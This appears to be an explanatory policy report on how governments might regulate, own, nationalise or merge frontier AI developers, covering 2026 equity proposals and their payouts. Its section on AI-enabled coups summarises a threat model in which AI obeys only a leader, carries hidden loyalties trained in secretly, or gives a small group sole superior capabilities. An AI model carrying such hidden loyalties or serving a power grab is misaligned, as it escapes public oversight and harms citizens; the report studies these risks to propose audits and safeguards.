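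Rules on interoperability make it easier to switch suppliers. Telephone customers used to lose their numbers when they changed companies, until regulators made the companies transfer them. The economist Minjung Park found in 2011 that American mobile prices fell after this rule took effect in 2003, by about 7 per cent for the heaviest users. A similar rule for AI might let a developer train a model with one cloud company and run it with another. This could help security as well as prices, because customers could move quickly if their supplier failed or came under attack, whereas the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

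Sitaraman and Narechania also suggest licences, which would let only approved companies enter parts of the industry. Licences can improve safety, as they do for airline pilots and nuclear power stations, but they can also protect the companies that already have them from competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry from 1938, admitted no new major airlines in forty years. Fares fell after Congress ended that system in 1978. AI licences would be less likely to keep new companies out if any company that met a published safety standard could get one.

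### Publicly owned AI

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper by Sitaraman and Pascal for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes combining utility rules with publicly owned AI. The government would build data centres, train models in them, organise its own data for the purpose and hire engineers to run it all. Private developers would continue to operate, much as private schools exist alongside public ones.

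They consider the engineers most important. The American government has relied on contractors for decades, with expensive failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website. Officials who build AI systems would also be better at judging what companies offer them. That judgment matters more now that the government examines frontier models before release and needs people who can tell whether a company's safety claims are true.

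The existing public programmes are small. The pilot National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing time and data, but Sitaraman and Pascal say it supports too few projects and isn't truly public. The Genesis Mission also relies partly on companies, and in its first year federal agencies committed only about a twentieth of what companies spend annually on developing models. Congress would have to provide far more money before a public laboratory could compete at the frontier.

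A more modest and apparently affordable option is for the government to run open-weight models on its own computers and adapt them for defence, public health or the courts. These models would lag behind the best private ones, but no supplier could withdraw them or change the terms, so the armed forces would have a fallback in a dispute like the one with Anthropic. However, spies would have another site to attack, and no one has shown that the government would guard it better than a company would.

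### Government shareholdings

Public AI would leave private companies' profits with their owners. In 2026, very different American politicians proposed taking a share of the companies instead.

#### The 2026 talks

NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that Sam Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that AI companies give the government some of their shares. The idea suited Trump, whose government has taken direct stakes in at least ten companies during his second term. It often received these stakes in return for federal money that Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) says was never meant to carry such a condition. It took 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, whose share price had roughly quadrupled by June 2026.

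That month Trump told reporters he would soon meet AI companies to discuss schemes in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". The remarks surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do with the shares. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. By 17 June they had decided nothing, the promised meeting had not happened, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coolly. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*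 (Ma, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation.

The proposal that Sacks was mocking came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who published a bill on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. A company with other businesses would have to separate them so that the tax fell only on AI. The president would appoint a seven-member board, subject to Senate approval, to oversee the fund. Sanders wants the board to use its votes to block company decisions that would put many people out of work. The fund could not sell its shares or bail out an AI company. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wanted the government to take half.

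On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman had been suggesting the idea for more than a year, so it can't have come from the June crackdown, though the timing looks suspicious. The administration had just asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to want the government on its side.

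These plans seem to have produced little by December. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) still described the fund as a proposal in late August, and no AI developer is known to have handed over shares since. It was unclear from the start how a developer could legally donate shares, and a tax would need approval from Congress. Sanders's bill had almost no chance under the Republicans and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders can reintroduce it under the Democrats, but Trump could veto it.

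#### What a stake would pay

OpenAI was worth $852 billion in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), so a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion. McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026) reports Sanders's estimate that the bill's fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 per cent a year, or $1,000 per person. This implies about 350 million residents. The table applies the same population and payout rate to smaller stakes, using Anthropic's $900 billion valuation from NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*.

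| Government's holding | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $122 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $87.6 billion | $250 | $13 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,000 | $1,000 |

A 5 per cent stake in one company could pay everyone $1,000 a year at this rate only if the company were worth $140 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

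Sanders's figure also depends on generous assumptions. If a half stake in the taxed companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion, eight times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Most of that value would have to come from other companies' AI businesses. And because the fund couldn't sell shares, its money would have to come from dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of the same class, so they would have to pay out about $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders admits that many AI companies aren't yet profitable. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he did not expect normal dividends "for a very long time".

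#### Regulator, customer and owner

The government already regulates AI companies and buys from them. As an owner, it would also gain when they sold more at higher prices. If safety officials imposed a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the government's 5 per cent stake would lose about $4.3 billion. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told NOTUS that the public shouldn't want a government that hesitates to enforce safety rules because doing so would hurt its investment. The government would also have more reason to rescue a failing company. Zuckerman suspects that this is the attraction for the companies, which may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit.

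The government already has a kind of stake in companies, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. It taxes a start-up's profits at the same rate as OpenAI's, so the tax gives it no reason to favour either. But if it owned 5 per cent of the leading developers and nothing of a newcomer, it would lose money whenever the newcomer took their customers. OpenAI has suggested that its competitors hand over equal stakes. The government would then have no financial reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but it would still have one to favour both over the next start-up. Government shareholdings could therefore create national champions even if nobody intended them to.

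The conflict also works in reverse, because an official who can withdraw a company's models from sale is in a strong position to ask it for shares. Mueller thinks the June export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards that.

Norway avoids most of these problems. Its oil fund holds over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen, and spreads the money across thousands of companies abroad. It doesn't buy shares in Norwegian companies, so Norwegian regulators have no investment in them to protect. An American fund built from American AI shares would instead concentrate its money in one domestic industry. Non-voting shares would limit political meddling, but the government would still lose money whenever it enforced a rule that was costly to those companies. A broad tax on profits would raise money for displaced workers with less conflict of interest, as long as the companies make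 profits.

### Nationalisation

Nationalisation would remove the private owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs can't be trusted with. Ackerman quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. People outside the companies can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to make the product sound powerful before a share sale, and either possibility is a reason to let the public see inside the companies.

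A president could not nationalize AI companies without an act of Congress. In April 1952, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners fair compensation. At their June valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $1.75 trillion, or $5,000 per resident, and the government would still have to decide what to do about Google.

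The United States has a precedent for a temporary takeover. In December 1917 the government took control of the railways under a wartime law, while the owners kept their property and received guaranteed payments. Officials ran the competing lines as one system and raised railway workers' pay, then returned the lines in 1920 after losing more than a billion dollars. But railway technology was mature, and officials mostly had to coordinate existing trains, whereas a government that took over AI companies would have to decide which research to fund.

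#### The case against state control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies. He argues that companies in a market can try different ideas and find out which ones work, while officials would have to guess in advance. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic supports his argument, since a government choosing a developer to own in 2015 would probably have picked Google. More broadly, the economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed studies of privatisation in 2001 and found that companies usually became more efficient and profitable after governments sold them.

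The objection from freedom seems stronger, because it would hold even if officials were brilliant managers. However powerful its AI, a company today has to obey courts and police it doesn't control, whereas a government that owned the AI would also command the police. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, the public learned of the dispute and judges reviewed the government's response. Had the government owned Anthropic, the demand would have been an instruction to its own employees and might have stayed secret. A governing party could also easily tilt a state-owned chatbot in its own favour, affecting the answers given to hundreds of millions of people.

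Supporters of nationalisation can answer that voters can remove a government, while almost nobody can remove a company's controlling shareholder. That is true as long as elections stay fair, and opponents fear that a government with this technology could make them unfair.

### A single national or allied project

A single project would merge the leading developers' work on AGI into one organisation, probably under government direction. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, compares one project with several on three points.

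Merging Western AI companies' efforts into a single project would end the race among them, which now discourages each company from pausing for safety work. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The project might have a longer lead and use it to slow down, or it might use its extra resources to go faster. China might also see a government-backed project as a bigger threat and speed up in response, as the security dilemma would suggest.

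Supporters of a single project expect the state to protect one organisation's information better than several companies can protect their own. Hadshar and Davidson consider the overall effect unclear. One large project may have as many staff, computers and suppliers to secure as the companies it replaces, and the government could help several companies with their security too. A single project would be a more tempting target and might provoke China into attacking earlier and harder. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos even though the Manhattan Project had armed guards and censored mail.

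Hadshar and Davidson's clearest finding is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no other Western developer to compete with, fewer outsiders would have access to the best AI, and its managers would be much closer to the government and armed forces. The researchers thought it more useful to work on safeguards that would help whether there was one project or several than to push for a merger.

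These conclusions come from reasoning, since nobody has tested them in practice. The case for merging has become somewhat stronger since 2024 because AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a race between American companies could do damage faster. But a single project would be no less dangerous politically.

Sharing the project with allies would put some limits on its leaders. William MacAskill and Hadshar have suggested Intelsat as a model, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network. The United States started with about 61 per cent of the votes but needed support from other members for important decisions. An AI project with similar rules would stop one president from deciding alone, and allies would not have to fear losing access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. But involving more governments would also give spies more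 places to work, and a system that might decide a war would be far harder to share than satellites that relayed telephone calls.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

People who want to seize power have always needed many others to obey them. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

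They describe three ways it could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then spread through the armed forces and government without anyone noticing. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. A single secret project makes the third route easier, because nobody outside would have anything comparable.

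Secrecy also weakens oversight. Only a handful of members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for. Truman had been vice president for nearly three months, but he learned the details only after Roosevelt died and he became president.

Leaving AI with private companies may be no better. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. An executive could build a hidden loyalty into an AI system as easily as an official could, and the public could not vote the executive out. Altman, who runs one of the few companies leading AI development, argued in June 2026 that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, as Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported.

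Several companies do have one advantage over a single project: each can notice and resist what another is doing. This check fails if they collude, or if one pulls far ahead in an intelligence explosion. It works best when the government is separate from all of them and can send in inspectors. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend outside audits for hidden loyalties, rules against training AI to help with a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. A government could impose all of these measures on private companies without owning them, and they would be just as necessary in a state project.

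### The proposals compared

On present evidence, utility-style rules and a modest public AI service look like the best places to start, since both add alternatives without putting anyone in sole charge. They would do little to prevent theft, which needs a separate security standard, or to help people who lose their jobs, who need tax-funded support. A single project makes sense only if a race between companies is more dangerous than giving one organisation control.

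The table compares each proposal with the arrangements of late 2026. Judgements marked (E) rest mainly on evidence, such as past cases or published figures, and those marked (A) rest mainly on argument. Much of the evidence comes from other industries.

| Proposal | Protection from rivals and theft | Competition | Political accountability | Benefit to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust remedies with security conditions | Little change if weights stay in one place (A) | Better, but slow (E) | Good when courts work in public (E) | Small; more employers can mean better pay for specialists (E) |
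| Utility-style rules | Easier to replace a failed supplier; little effect on theft (A) | Better from easier switching (E); worse if licences keep newcomers out (E) | Good if the regulator is independent (A) | Indirect, through lower prices (A) |
| Publicly owned AI alongside private firms | A fallback for the state, but another site to guard (A) | Slightly better (A) | Better, with more expertise in government (A) | Small (A) |
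| Government shareholdings of 5% | No clear effect (A) | Worse if only the leading firms are included (A) | Worse, because the regulator is also an owner (A) | About $6 a year per resident from OpenAI (E) |
| Full nationalisation | Unclear; state secrecy has failed before (E) | Much worse (E) | Voters gain a say, but companies can no longer refuse the state (A) | Possible gains in pay, as on the railways (E) |
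| Single national project | Unclear; fewer organisations but a bigger target (A) | None among Western frontier developers (A) | Worst if secret (E) | No direct benefit (A) |
| Single allied project | As for a national project, with more governments to infiltrate (A) | None among Western frontier developers (A) | Better than a national project if allies' votes count (A) | No direct benefit (A) |
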